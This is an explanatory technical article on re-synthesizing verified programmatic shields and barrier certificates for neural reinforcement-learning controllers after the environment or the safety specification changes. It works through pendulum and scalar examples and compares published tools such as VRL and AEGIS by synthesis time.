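# Re-synthesizing verified shields when the environment or the safety rules change

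## What is a verified programmatic shield, and what does its proof rest on?

Reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error. The network acts on a system, often a simulated one, and receives a numerical reward for each action. An algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that later actions earn more reward. Engineers use this method to build controllers for physical machines such as drones and cars. The trained network, called a neural policy, takes in the machine's state and outputs a control action. Training does not guarantee that the machine will stay out of dangerous states, even with a large penalty for crashing, because it covers only a finite number of runs, each of finite length.

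A shield is a separate component that checks each action of the neural policy and replaces those that could lead to danger. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield in advance from a safety requirement and a simplified model of the environment, and aim for it to interfere as little as possible. Their method needs a model with finitely many states. In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) say that such a model is typically too coarse to be useful or too big to analyse when a machine's position and speed vary continuously. Their own programmatic shields work directly on the continuous system. Each consists of a short backup program, which they prove safe, and a rule that decides when this program overrides the neural policy.

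### The pendulum and its model

The running example of Zhu and colleagues is an inverted pendulum, a rod that a controller has to keep upright. Its state s consists of the rod's angle η from the vertical and its angular velocity ω. The action a is a single number that sets how hard the controller pushes and in which direction.

The safety specification defines two sets of states. In the initial states S0, η and ω both lie between −20° and 20° (velocity in degrees per unit of time). In the unsafe states Su, η or ω reaches 90° in either direction. An angle of 90° means the pendulum has fallen over.

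The dynamics f give the rate at which the state changes under an action, and they contain the pendulum's mass and length. Zhu and colleagues derive f from textbook mechanics and replace its non-polynomial terms with polynomial approximations. A digital controller only acts at intervals, so they treat the action as constant over a short time step t and approximate the next state s′ by Euler's method, which follows the current rate of change in a straight line:

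s′ = s + f(s, a) · t

In their experiments, t is 0.01 seconds. The model can also include a disturbance d, added to f, whose value is unknown but within fixed bounds. In their lane-keeping benchmark, d is the curvature of the road.

### Why not prove the network itself safe?

Verifying the network directly means substituting its output for a in the step equation and showing that no trajectory from S0 ever reaches Su. This is hard because the proof must cover any number of steps. Verifiers usually start from the set of all initial states, compute a set that is sure to contain every state one step later, and repeat. Each computed set tends to be somewhat larger than the true one, and the excess carries over into the next step. After enough steps, the computed set can overlap Su even if the real system would never get there. Exact computation does not solve this in general. *Verification-Guided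 Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) cites an old result that exact reachability is undecidable for sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching.

In 2019 Zhu and colleagues found the leading network verifiers ineffective for this job. The tools have improved a lot since then. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) tested a new verifier on 12 problems from a 2025 benchmark suite. It handled 10, more than any of the five tools they compared it with. But the problems have horizons of 10 to 50 steps, and 50 steps is half a second at the pendulum's step length. No tool in the comparison handled the quadrotor or the spacecraft docking problem.

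Proofs over unlimited time now exist for some neural policies. In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) prove that a car steered by a network never leaves the road in a shifting crosswind. They use a specialised solver to check that the network's output satisfies an inequality, and prove in a theorem prover that any controller satisfying it keeps the car on the road. But someone has to find the right inequality and carry out the proof for each system, and the network itself must still be verified.

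### Proving the backup program safe

Zhu and colleagues leave the network alone and prove something much simpler safe. Their backup program for the pendulum is one line:

a = −12.05η − 5.87ω

If the pendulum leans right and is moving right, both terms are negative and the program pushes left. It pushes harder the further the pendulum leans and the faster it moves. The program is a mediocre everyday controller. On all 15 of the paper's main benchmarks, such programs running alone took longer to settle the system than the shielded network did, and nearly three times as long for a pole balanced on a cart. The program's advantage is that a proof about it is feasible.

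The proof consists of finding an inductive invariant: a set of states that contains every initial state and no unsafe state, and that the system never leaves while the backup program is in control. To get such a set, Zhu and colleagues search for a barrier certificate, a function E that assigns a number to every state and meets three conditions:

1. E(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s in Su.
2. E(s) ≤ 0 for every initial state s in S0.
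3. E(s′) − E(s) ≤ 0 for every transition from a state s to a next state s′ under the backup program.

The invariant is the set of states where E is zero or negative. The system starts inside it (condition 2), and the value of E cannot rise from one step to the next (condition 3), so the system stays inside it. Every unsafe state has a positive value (condition 1), so the system never reaches one. The proof covers any number of steps without computing the pendulum's future positions, because condition 3 holds for a step from any state.

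This way of proving safety goes back to Prajna and Jadbabaie's *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, which works mainly in continuous time. The paper gives two versions of the third condition, one that forbids E to increase at states where E equals zero and a stricter one that forbids it at every state. The stricter version proves fewer systems safe, but any weighted average of two certificates that satisfy it is also valid, so standard convex optimisation software can search for one. Condition 3 above is the discrete-time form of the stricter version. Checking only the states where E equals zero would not be enough in discrete time, because a step can jump over them.

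In a toy system, the state is a position x, the action a is a velocity, and the time step is 0.1 seconds, so x′ = x + 0.1a. The system starts with x between −0.5 and 0.5 and is unsafe when |x| ≥ 1. The backup program a = −x gives x′ = 0.9x, and the candidate function is E(x) = x² − 0.25. E is at least 0.75 on the unsafe states and at most 0 on the initial states. Over one step it changes by 0.81x² − x² = −0.19x², which is never positive. All three conditions hold, and the invariant is the interval from −0.5 to 0.5.

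For the pendulum, E is a degree-four polynomial in η and ω, and a solver finds its coefficients. A backup program sometimes needs more than one linear law. When Zhu and colleagues tightened the limit on the pendulum's angle to 23°, the program needed three, each with its own polynomial. The program applies the first law whose polynomial is zero or negative at the current state, and the invariant is the union of the three regions.

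### The override rule

So far the proof covers only the backup program, not the network. The override rule connects the two. At every time step, the shield uses the model to predict the state that the network's action would lead to. If that state lies in the invariant, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, it uses the backup program's action instead, which counts as one intervention.

The system therefore stays safe whatever the network does. Suppose the current state is in the invariant. If the network's action passes the check, the next state is in the invariant too. Otherwise the backup program acts, and condition 3 keeps the system inside. In the toy system, if x is 0.45, an action of 0.4 would move the system to 0.49, so the shield allows it. An action of 1 would move it to 0.55, where E is positive, so the shield substitutes −0.45 and the system moves to 0.405.

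The value 0.55 is far from the unsafe region, which starts at 1. A shield that blocked only the actions leading directly into Su would act too late. Kresse and colleagues give the example of a car approaching an obstacle too fast to brake in time. It has not hit anything yet, but no available action can prevent the crash. From any state in the invariant, the system is known to stay safe if it follows the backup program from there on. However, the shield also rejects some harmless actions, because a state outside the invariant may be safe but lack a proof.

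The Simplex architecture, in which a simpler, proven controller can take over from an unverified one, is older than shielding for neural policies. *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* describes a version that uses barrier certificates to decide when to switch. The proven controller takes over if the unverified one could take the system out of the certified region within one decision period. Zhu and colleagues add a way to construct the backup program automatically, using the neural policy as a guide.

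In their simulations, the shield rarely had to act on the pendulum, and with the 90° limit it never did. With a limit of 30° on both angle and angular velocity, the unshielded network entered the unsafe region 41 times in 1000 runs of 5000 steps each. The shield prevented all 41 and overrode 414 of the five million decisions.

### What the proof depends on

In the proof, the unsafe set Su appears only in condition 1 and the initial set S0 only in condition 2. The dynamics f, the time step t and the bound on the disturbance d all appear in condition 3. They also matter at runtime, because the override rule uses the same model to predict the next state.

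Condition 3 can easily break in the toy system. If the controller acts every 2.5 seconds instead of every 0.1, the same backup program gives x′ = −1.5x, so x overshoots further with each step and E grows by 1.25x². A motor 25 times as strong, at the old time step, has the same effect. In both cases the certificate no longer holds, although the specification has not changed.

Adding a disturbance d to the original toy system gives x′ = 0.9x + 0.1d. The backup program keeps x between −0.5 and 0.5 as long as d also stays between −0.5 and 0.5, but not if the bound on d is raised to 0.6. Condition 3 as printed fails for any nonzero disturbance, because E is at its minimum at x = 0 and the slightest push raises it. The safety argument needs only the weaker condition that a state with E ≤ 0 never leads to one with E > 0.

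A disturbance also complicates the override rule. Zhu and colleagues write the rule as a test of one predicted next state, but a disturbance makes a range of next states possible, and all of them must lie in the invariant. Xiong and Jagannathan's *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) accounts for this by comparing the full range of next states under the network's action with a previously verified region.

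None of the three conditions involves the network's weights, and the override rule depends on the network only through its output at the current state. The guarantee would therefore hold even for a network with random weights, though the shield would presumably have to intervene far more often. Xiong and Jagannathan describe this as decoupling safety verification from the complexity of the network. The decoupling comes from certifying the backup program, and barrier certificates alone do not provide it. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026), for instance, works with certificates for the system as controlled by the network. The transitions in the third condition are then the network's own, so changing the weights changes what must be proved.

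The network's weights influence which backup program Zhu and colleagues' search finds, because the search favours programs that imitate the network. But once the search has produced a program and a certificate, anyone can check the three conditions without the network.

A heavier pendulum changes f, and using the pendulum in a Segway that must not swing past 30° changes Su. In either case, the old proof may no longer apply. Restoring the guarantee takes a new backup program and a new certificate, but the network can stay as it is because its weights were never part of the proof. Zhu and colleagues call the search for a new program "substantially easier to achieve than training a new neural network policy from scratch", and at that point in the paper they base this on their own experience.

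Different parts of the paper make different claims about how much the environment can change. The abstract claims safety even in "unanticipated or previously unobserved environments". The experimental section refers to environments that change slightly, and the discussion of related work says that new shields need no retraining "under reasonable changes to the environment", without defining "reasonable". The three conditions imply that the network can be kept, provided that a new backup program and certificate exist and the search finds them. The claim that the search takes less time than retraining is empirical.

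## What has to be rebuilt after a change, and how is it done?

How much of a shield survives depends on the change. Sometimes the old backup program and certificate still satisfy all three conditions, and sometimes no shield can exist at all. A system with a single state variable s shows what lies in between. Its next state is

s′ = s + 0.1(ks + a)

The constant k sets how fast the system drifts away from zero when the controller does nothing, as a leaning pendulum keeps falling. At first k = 1. The system starts with |s| ≤ 0.8 and is unsafe when |s| ≥ 1.5. The backup program a = −3s gives s′ = 0.8s, and the certificate is E(s) = s² − 1. E is at most −0.36 on the initial states and at least 1.25 on the unsafe ones. Each step under the backup program changes E by 0.64s² − s² = −0.36s², which is never positive. The invariant is the interval from −1 to 1.

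### When the old proof still holds

Suppose k doubles to 2. The same backup program now gives s′ = 0.9s, and E changes by −0.19s² per step, which is still never positive. The other two conditions do not contain k. The old program and certificate therefore still prove the system safe, so no new search is needed. Re-checking means testing the old program and certificate with the new numbers. In this example they pass up to k = 3, where the backup program can only just hold the state in place.

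The shield's override rule still has to be updated with the new k, because it uses the model to predict the next state. At s = 0.9, the action a = 0 leads to 0.99 under the old model and to 1.08 under the new one. A shield that kept k = 1 would allow the action and let the system leave the invariant.

A stricter safety specification can also pass. If the system becomes unsafe at 1.2 instead of 1.5, E is still at least 0.44 on the unsafe states. A new obstacle does not affect the proof if it lies entirely outside the invariant, because the shielded system never goes there. Neither does a change in the dynamics that affects only states outside the invariant. Condition 3 as printed may then fail, since it covers every state, but the weaker condition that no step leaves the invariant still holds.

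### When only the certificate has to change

Now let k = 1 again, and let the system become unsafe at |s| ≥ 0.9. At s = 0.9, the old certificate has the value −0.19, so condition 1 fails. The backup program is still safe, because it shrinks s by a fifth at every step and never reaches 0.9 from a start at 0.8 or below. The old invariant was larger than it needed to be, and it now overlaps the unsafe states.

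A smaller constant solves the problem. E(s) = s² − 0.7 is at least 0.11 on the new unsafe states and at most −0.06 on the initial states. Condition 3 still holds because the constant cancels when one value of E is subtracted from another. The invariant now runs from about −0.84 to 0.84.

The new certificate allows the neural policy fewer actions. Suppose s = 0.8 and the network chooses a = 0, which would move the system to 0.88. The old certificate's value at 0.88 is −0.23, so the old shield allows the action. The new certificate's value is 0.07, so the new shield substitutes the backup program's action, −2.4, and the system moves to 0.64. The state 0.88 is still safe, but a second action of 0 would move the system to 0.97, which is unsafe under the new rule, and the old shield would allow that action too.

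If the operator replaces the certificate while the system is running, the new proof covers the system only once its state is inside the new invariant. A state of 0.85, for example, is safe and lies in the old invariant but outside the new one. The operator therefore has to switch while the state is inside the new invariant or restart the system from an initial state.

### When the program has to change, or nothing helps

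With k = 4 and the original limit of 1.5, the old backup program gives s′ = 1.1s. Starting from s = 0.8, the system becomes unsafe after seven steps, so no certificate can prove this program safe. A stronger program, a = −6s, brings back s′ = 0.8s, and the old certificate s² − 1 is valid again. Full re-synthesis means searching for both a new program and a certificate for it.

Some changes rule out every shield. If the system is unsafe at |s| ≥ 0.75 but may start anywhere up to 0.8, it can start in an unsafe state. A weak motor can also make a shield impossible. Suppose k = 4 and the controller can only produce actions between −2 and 2. At s = 0.8, the drift adds 0.32 per step and the strongest action subtracts only 0.2. From any state above 0.5, s keeps growing whatever the controller does, and from 0.8 the system becomes unsafe in four steps. The engineer then has to fit a stronger motor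 or restrict the initial states to |s| ≤ 0.5, where a = −4s can hold the system still.

The new program is obvious in this example, but a computer has to find it when the system has several state variables and nonlinear dynamics.

### Searching for a new program

After a change, Zhu and colleagues rerun their whole synthesis procedure rather than re-check the old shield. The procedure takes the neural policy, a sketch of the backup program and a description of the new environment, which consists of the dynamics, the initial states and the unsafe states.

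A sketch is a template with blanks. For the pendulum, Zhu and colleagues use

return θ1·η + θ2·ω

where θ1 and θ2 are the unknown coefficients. The sketch usually carries over unchanged, because a heavier pendulum still has an angle and an angular velocity.

The old coefficients do not carry over. The search sets θ1 and θ2 to zero, which gives a program that does nothing, and improves them step by step:

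1. It runs the current program in the model of the new environment and records the states that the system passes through.
2. At each of these states, it compares the program's action with the action that the neural policy would take. The score is minus the squared difference.
3. If the state is unsafe, the score is a large negative constant instead.
4. It tries coefficients a small random distance away and moves towards those with a better total score.

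The search repeats these steps until the coefficients converge. For the original pendulum, they converged to −12.05 and −5.87. The search needs only the network's outputs, so it would work just as well with a network whose weights the engineer cannot inspect.

The score rewards a program for staying safe and for resembling the network. Zhu and colleagues reward resemblance because they expect a shield built from a similar program to interrupt the network less often. Resemblance also keeps the search close to actions known to work. After the dynamics change, however, the score rewards resemblance to a network trained on the old system.

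In the scalar example, suppose the old network behaves like a = −3.5s, which was more than enough at k = 1. At k = 4, a program a = θs keeps the state from growing only if θ is −4 or below. But the search checks safety only on simulated runs of finite length. If each run lasts 100 steps, the program a = −3.95s never incurs the penalty, because the state grows by 0.5% per step and only gets from 0.8 to about 1.32. This program would score better than a = −4s because −3.95 is closer to the network's −3.5, yet the system would become unsafe after 127 steps. A good score therefore doesn't prove that a program is safe, so the procedure needs a separate verification step.

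Xiong and Jagannathan report that deriving a program by imitating the network works well only when the network's objective is aligned with safety, and that it often fails to produce a verifiable program when the objective is complex. For instance, a network trained to drive fast may be a poor model for a program whose only job is to avoid crashes. They instead generate their linear programs from the dynamics, using the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR). This standard method computes the linear control law that minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations from the target state and squared control effort. They vary the weights and the dynamics at random to get a family of programs to choose from.

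*Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2024) also starts from LQR. One of its examples is the same pendulum, with initial states up to 20° and a limit of 30°. The first LQR program could not keep the pendulum safe when it started at the corner of the initial region, where both the angle and the angular velocity are 20°. The algorithm used this state as a counterexample and adjusted the program until it could handle every initial state. Each coefficient changed by about 1% or less.

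A new backup program does not have to come from the old network. The network matters later in Shi and colleagues' method, when the shield overrides its action if that action differs from the backup program's by more than a threshold, which is about 0.22 for the pendulum. An optimiser chooses the threshold to avoid both safety violations and unnecessary interventions. The threshold would also need retuning after a change, and Shi and colleagues note that a badly chosen one can leave the system unsafe. Zhu and colleagues' rule has no threshold to tune, because it checks the predicted next state against the invariant.

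### Searching for a new certificate

Once the search has produced a program, a solver looks for a matching certificate. This step also uses a sketch, a polynomial of a chosen degree with unknown coefficients. Shi and colleagues refer to Zhu and colleagues' tool as VRL and print one of its shields for a quadcopter. The certificate is a degree-four polynomial in the angle and the angular velocity, with 15 terms. A full degree-four polynomial has 70 terms with four state variables and 495 with eight.

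The solver has to choose these coefficients so that the three conditions hold at infinitely many states. It cannot test the states one by one. Instead, it looks for a way to write each condition in terms of sums of squares, because a sum of squares is never negative. In the scalar example with k = 1 and a limit of 0.9, the new certificate E(s) = s² − 0.7 passes as follows:

- **Unsafe states.** E(s) = (s² − 0.81) + 0.11. The bracket is zero or positive whenever |s| ≥ 0.9, so E is positive there.
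- **Initial states.** −E(s) = (0.64 − s²) + 0.06. The bracket is zero or positive whenever |s| ≤ 0.8, so E is negative there.
- **Transitions.** E(s) − E(s′) = 0.36s² = (0.6s)². This is a square, so E never increases.

Each line is a short piece of algebra that covers every state at once. In larger problems, the brackets may be multiplied by further sums of squares, which the solver also has to find.

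Finding the program first makes this step much easier, because the unknown coefficients of E then enter the conditions only linearly. This makes the search a convex problem, so a solver can't get stuck at a local optimum that isn't global. If the program's coefficients were also unknown, the conditions would contain products of the two sets of unknowns. For example, with E(s) = cs² − 1 and a = θs, condition 3 contains c(1 + 0.1(k + θ))².

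The drawback of this order is that the search may pick a program for which no certificate exists. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (2023) describes searching for the controller and the certificate together instead. One component proposes values for both, and another checks them and returns counterexamples if the conditions fail. The first component can then adjust the controller, the certificate or both. In VRL, by contrast, a program without a certificate goes back to the random search.

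The new shield keeps the old polynomial's degree unless the engineer changes it, but it does not reuse the old coefficients. This matters most when only the unsafe states have changed, because the old program may then need only a new certificate. VRL never tries to find a new certificate for the old program and instead gives the solver a program from the new search.

### Adding branches

A single linear program may not be able to handle all initial states, or the solver may not find a certificate that covers them all. In that case, VRL divides the problem up. It keeps a list of programs with their certificates and a record of the states that they cover, and both are empty at the start. Then it proceeds like this:

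1. It picks an initial state that no program on the list covers yet.
2. It draws a box around this state. At first the box is large enough to contain all initial states.
3. It searches for a program and a certificate for the initial states inside the box.
4. If the solver finds no certificate, it halves the size of the box and searches again.
5. If the solver finds one, the program and the certificate go on the list, and the whole new invariant counts as covered.

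This continues until the list covers every initial state. A smaller box makes the search easier because condition 2 then applies to fewer states, so a smaller invariant is enough, and because the program has to handle fewer starting positions. The new invariant is often larger than the box, so a few branches may be enough.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with the Duffing oscillator, a damped oscillator whose restoring force is not proportional to its displacement. The first linear law had a valid certificate, but its invariant did not cover all the initial states. The procedure then picked one of the uncovered states and found a second law, and the two invariants together covered the whole initial region.

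The finished program may switch laws between steps if the system has moved into a region earlier on the list. Zhu and colleagues prove that switching is safe, because each law keeps the system inside that law's region and no region contains an unsafe state.

After a change, VRL starts with empty lists and rebuilds every branch, even if some of the old branches would still pass a re-check. Suppose the old shield had three branches and a new obstacle overlapped the invariant of only one. The other two would remain valid, and a search that kept them would only have to cover the part of the initial region that they don't.

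### The pendulum with tighter limits

Zhu and colleagues demonstrate re-synthesis on the pendulum by lowering both limits from 90° to 30°, as for the Segway. The dynamics, the initial states and the network stay the same. The network was trained when a 40° lean still counted as safe, so it did not have to learn to avoid one.

The new shield prevented all 41 failures that the network had on its own in 1000 runs of 50 simulated seconds each. It intervened 414 times, about once in every 12,000 decisions, or roughly ten times for each failure it prevented.

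The old shield would probably have prevented none of these failures. Under the 90° limit, it never intervened in the simulations. It would have kept enforcing that limit correctly, and a pendulum at 40° does not violate it. A shield that still works as designed can therefore be useless after the rules change, and its behaviour would not reveal this.

This case is an easy test of re-synthesis, though. It has only two state variables, and the network already met the new limits in about 96% of the runs without help. The change also affects only condition 1, since the dynamics and the initial states stay the same. It therefore resembles the scalar example with the limit of 0.9, where the old program needed only a smaller invariant, and the same may have been true here. Zhu and colleagues print the backup programs for the limits of 90° and 23° but not the one for 30°, so it is unclear how much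 the program had to change.

The 23° limit was clearly harder to meet and took three linear laws. A pendulum that starts at 20° moving outwards has only 3° in which to stop.

### Does VRL build new shields from old ones?

To synthesize a new shield, Zhu and colleagues' published algorithm reuses the two sketches and the network that guided the search, but not the old shield itself. The random search starts from zero, the solver starts without the old certificate, and the list of branches starts empty. In their discussion of related work, they describe synthesizing new shields "from existing ones", which is accurate only if it means that the engineer can reuse the same set-up.

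A search from scratch may still be far quicker than retraining a network, so the claim that re-synthesis takes little computation can still hold. Such a search also avoids the risk of a bad starting point. But a small change takes about as much computation as a large one. When k went from 1 to 2 in the scalar example, the old shield passed a re-check that took one line of algebra, whereas VRL would have run the full search.

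Lutz, Spaan and Lukina (2025), in *VeRecycle*, measured how much work an old certificate can save. Their system is a simulated robot that moves between nine rooms under the control of neural policies. Here the certificates are neural networks too, and they give probabilities. Each one proves that the robot will get from one room to the next without hitting a wall with at least some probability, such as 0.88. Lutz and colleagues then assumed that the dynamics in one room had changed in an unknown way, for example because of spilled water, and treated that room as unsafe. Over 63 combinations of task and changed room, they compared three ways to restore the guarantee:

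- **Starting from scratch.** Training and verifying a new certificate took about 15 minutes on average.
- **Starting from the old certificate.** Using it as the first candidate and refining it where necessary took about a tenth of that time.
- **Re-checking.** Verifying the old certificate against a probability that they already knew to be correct was faster still.

Refining a high-quality original certificate also gave a higher average guaranteed probability than building one from scratch (0.64 compared with 0.53).

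Lutz and colleagues found an even faster method for changes confined to a known region. Their certificate is at most 1 on the initial states, and it tends to fall as the robot moves towards its target. The higher its value somewhere, the less likely the robot is to end up there. If its lowest value anywhere in the changed room is 4, the robot enters that room with probability at most 1/4. The guarantee is then at least the lower of 0.75 and the original figure, no matter what happens inside the room. Computing this takes about a thousandth of the time needed to compute a new certificate, because it involves only the changed room. But if the lowest value is below 1, the method gives no guarantee.

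These savings would not transfer directly to VRL. Water on the floor of one room is a local change, whereas a heavier pendulum behaves differently in every position. Neural certificates also take a long time to train, so a good starting point saves a lot of time, but the usual solvers for sum-of-squares problems benefit much less from one.

In VRL, the savings would have to come mostly from avoiding the random search. An engineer could first re-check the old program and certificate, which takes no search. If they fail, the engineer could look for a new certificate for the old program by solving a single convex problem. A new program is necessary only if that fails too, and the search for it could start from the old coefficients instead of zero. For the pendulum, the search would start at −12.05 and −5.87, which may already be close to the answer if the pendulum has become only slightly heavier.

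## How fast is re-synthesis, and compared with what?

Zhu and colleagues tested their claim on four changed environments. They had trained neural policies, each with two hidden layers of 1200 and 900 neurons, for the cart-pole (a pole balanced on a cart), the pendulum and a self-driving car. They then changed the dynamics or the safety specification and ran VRL on the new environment without changing the networks.

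| System | Change | Time to synthesize the new shield | 1500 s divided by this time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Pole 0.15 m longer | 239 s | 6.3 |
| Pendulum | 0.3 kg heavier | 581 s | 2.6 |
| Pendulum | 0.15 m longer | 483 s | 3.1 |
| Self-driving car | New obstacle to avoid | 392 s | 3.8 |

VRL found a new shield in all four cases, taking four to ten minutes each time. The last column compares this with training time. Zhu and colleagues say these networks took "at least 1500 seconds" to train, so the ratios are minimums. They trained with DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), a standard algorithm for continuous actions, on an ordinary desktop processor.

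Re-synthesis would therefore save at least 15 to 21 minutes per change if retraining took as long as the 1500 seconds of training in the original environment. Zhu and colleagues did not time any retraining or fine-tuning in a changed environment. It could be much quicker, because an engineer would probably start from the old weights, and a network that can balance one pole may need little training to balance a slightly longer one. It could also be slower if the new environment is harder to control.

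In another respect, the comparison understates how long retraining takes, because a retrained network comes without a proof and still needs a new shield to guarantee safety. For the cart-pole, the choice is between 239 seconds of synthesis and at least 1500 seconds of training followed by another synthesis. The second synthesis might be a bit quicker, since VRL's search imitates the network and a network trained for the new environment is a better model to imitate. Retraining may also give better everyday control.

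### Was a full search necessary?

A re-check of the old shield might have spared VRL some of this work, as a rough calculation for the pendulum shows. Suppose that the original pendulum is 1 m long and weighs 1 kg, that the action is a torque at the pivot, and that the backup program is the one for the 90° limit, a = −12.05η − 5.87ω. When the pendulum leans by a small angle η (in radians), gravity and the first term of the program together accelerate it by

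(9.8/l − 12.05/(m·l²)) · η

where l is the length and m the mass. For the original pendulum this is −2.25η. The minus sign means that the pendulum returns to the vertical.

With l = 1.15, the result is −0.59η, so the pendulum still returns to the vertical, but the push is much weaker. With m = 1.3, the result is +0.53η, so the pendulum drifts away from the vertical. The drift stops at a lean of about 33° because the pull of gravity grows more slowly than the angle. The old program would still be safe under a 90° limit, though it could no longer hold the pendulum upright. Under a 30° limit it would be unsafe, and the engineer would need a new one.

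If the old program can still be verified, the repair could be much faster. Zhu and colleagues timed the verification step separately for the pendulum, and it took about 23 seconds, roughly a twentieth of the 483 seconds that VRL took on the longer pendulum. An engineer who first looked for a new certificate for the old program would lose less than half a minute if none was found, and might avoid the rest of the search.

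### When synthesis took longer than training

Zhu and colleagues' main benchmarks, where VRL builds a shield for the first time, give a less favourable picture. The networks there are smaller and train faster. On three of the 15 benchmarks, synthesis took longer than training:

| Benchmark | Training | Synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with a 23° limit | 962 s | 1107 s |
| Cart-pole | 990 s | 998 s |
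| Platoon of eight cars | 1165 s | 1217 s |

VRL starts afresh after every change, so if the first synthesis is hard, later ones may be hard too. Two of the three systems, the pendulum and the cart-pole, also appear in the change experiment, where synthesis looks clearly faster than training a network. This is partly because the larger networks used there took at least 50% longer to train than the smaller ones. Synthesis for the heavier pendulum took 581 seconds. If that were compared with the 962 seconds it took to train the smaller network, the ratio would be 1.7 instead of 2.6.

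That adjustment is not quite fair, because the size of the network also affects the synthesis time. For the pendulum with the 23° limit, verifying the three certificates at 23 seconds each accounts for about 70 of the 1107 seconds. The rest presumably went into failed attempts and the random search for programs. Zhu and colleagues say that on the simple benchmarks most of the synthesis time goes into querying the neural policy.

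Each new set of coefficients takes the system through different states, and the search has to query the network again at each one. A network with hidden layers of 1200 and 900 neurons has more than a million weights between those two layers alone, so one query takes over a million multiplications, compared with two for the pendulum's backup program.

This overhead should be fairly easy to reduce. Only the candidate program controls the simulated run, so the tool could record the whole run first and then pass all its states through the network in one batch, which a graphics processor (GPU) does very efficiently. The same method would therefore probably take much less time today than it did in 2019. Two later tools go further and leave the network out of the program search altogether.

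### AEGIS: a linear model and a quick safety check

In AEGIS, the tool built by Shi and colleagues, the backup program starts from the linear-quadratic regulator. The regulator needs a linear model of the system, so AEGIS first builds one by changing each state variable and the action by a tiny amount and recording how the system's rate of change responds. The results form two matrices, A and B, and the model approximates the rate of change as As + Bc, where s is the state and c is the action.

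AEGIS then checks whether the program is safe from every initial state. It computes the maximal output admissible set, the set of all states from which the program keeps the linear model within its limits forever, instead of searching for a polynomial certificate. For example, if the pendulum's limits are 30° and 30° per second, a pendulum that leans 29.9° and moves outwards at 29° per second is within them, but a hundredth of a second later its angle is about 30.2°. The computation removes such states, then those that would leave the limits two steps later, and so on. Once a further step removes nothing, the remaining states are safe for all time.

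Each of these checks is a linear program, a problem of maximising a linear quantity over a region with flat sides, which solvers can do very fast. If some initial states lie outside the final set, AEGIS simulates the system from each one, tries slightly different coefficients and moves towards those that earn more reward from the environment. Shi and colleagues avoid imitating the network at this stage because the network itself may be unsafe.

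AEGIS uses the network only in the final step, when it chooses the threshold for overriding the network. Each candidate threshold needs its own simulations, so AEGIS saves time with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the thresholds tried so far and uses that model to pick the next one. The choice of threshold is based on simulation and isn't backed by a proof.

Shi and colleagues ran both tools ten times on each of eight systems, on the same server:

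| System | VRL | AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 28 s | 14 s |
| Pendulum, 1.0 m | 439 s | 85 s |
| Pendulum, 1.5 m | 676 s | 254 s |
| Cart-pole, smaller network | 395 s | 118 s |
| Cart-pole, larger network | 503 s | 222 s |
| Self-driving car, 2.0 m limit | 281 s | 43 s |
| Self-driving car, 1.5 m limit | 226 s | 46 s |
| Platoon of four cars | 149 s | 117 s |
| Average | 337 s | 112 s |

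AEGIS was faster on all eight, by a factor of three on average. The VRL times are also useful because a different team measured them on a different machine, and they are roughly as long as those Zhu and colleagues reported.

The experiments on the two pendulums and the two self-driving cars don't test re-synthesis, although each pair resembles an environment before and after a change. Shi and colleagues trained policies for all eight systems, and they report no run in which a network trained for the 1.0 m pendulum controlled the 1.5 m one. The times are still a fair guide to re-synthesis, because VRL would run the same procedure with an old network as with a new one, and AEGIS finds its backup program without any network. However, the table doesn't show how much an ill-suited old network would slow VRL's search or AEGIS's choice of threshold.

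The pairs also show that changing one number can greatly change the time needed to synthesize a shield. With the longer pendulum, VRL took about 50% longer and AEGIS took three times as long. But tightening the limit on the car's distance from the centre of the road from 2.0 to 1.5 m hardly affected AEGIS's time and made VRL faster.

Shi and colleagues' two cart-poles have the same limits, but one has a network ten times as large as the other's. The larger network added 108 seconds to VRL's time and 104 seconds to AEGIS's, which was a larger relative increase for AEGIS because its time nearly doubled. These figures do not fit well with their conclusion that AEGIS's time stays fairly stable as the network grows while VRL's rises sharply. Harder constraint solving, which they suggest as the reason for VRL's rise, is an unlikely cause because the conditions on a certificate do not contain the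 network. A simpler explanation is that both tools run the network many times in simulation, and a larger network takes longer to run.

AEGIS's speed comes with a restriction on the safety specification. Its linear programs need a convex set of safe states, meaning that the straight line between any two safe states must also be safe. Limits on an angle or a speed give a convex set, but an obstacle in the middle of a road usually makes the set non-convex, so AEGIS could probably not handle the fourth change in the 2019 experiment. VRL did find a shield for the car with the added obstacle, even though Shi and colleagues say that it has the same restriction. VRL relies on convexity in the search for the certificate's coefficients, not in the shape of the safe region.

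### Verification in about a second

Xiong and Jagannathan's method is faster still. It verified a backup controller in 0.82 seconds on average for the pendulum and 1.24 seconds for the cart-pole. These times include any repeated attempts and do not involve the neural policy.

The method takes a family of ten linear laws and searches for a schedule of which law to use at each time. For the pendulum and the cart-pole, the schedule covers 500 time steps and can switch laws every 100 steps, so there are five choices among ten laws, or 100,000 possible schedules. For the systems with 1000 steps, there are ten billion possible schedules.

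Checking one schedule takes little computation because the model is linear. Under a fixed schedule, the combined effect of any number of steps is a single matrix, apart from the noise. The method can therefore go straight from the box of initial states to the possible states at, for example, step 300 and test whether any are unsafe. The enclosures of possible states don't get looser at every step, as they tend to when a verifier works through a neural network.

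The method also avoids checking most schedules. If a schedule has already accumulated more risk than the best one so far could have in total, the search drops it and all others that begin the same way. If two schedules reach the same step and one's possible states all lie within the other's, the search drops the one with the larger set. Xiong and Jagannathan estimate that they typically found a good schedule after checking fewer than 2000 schedules.

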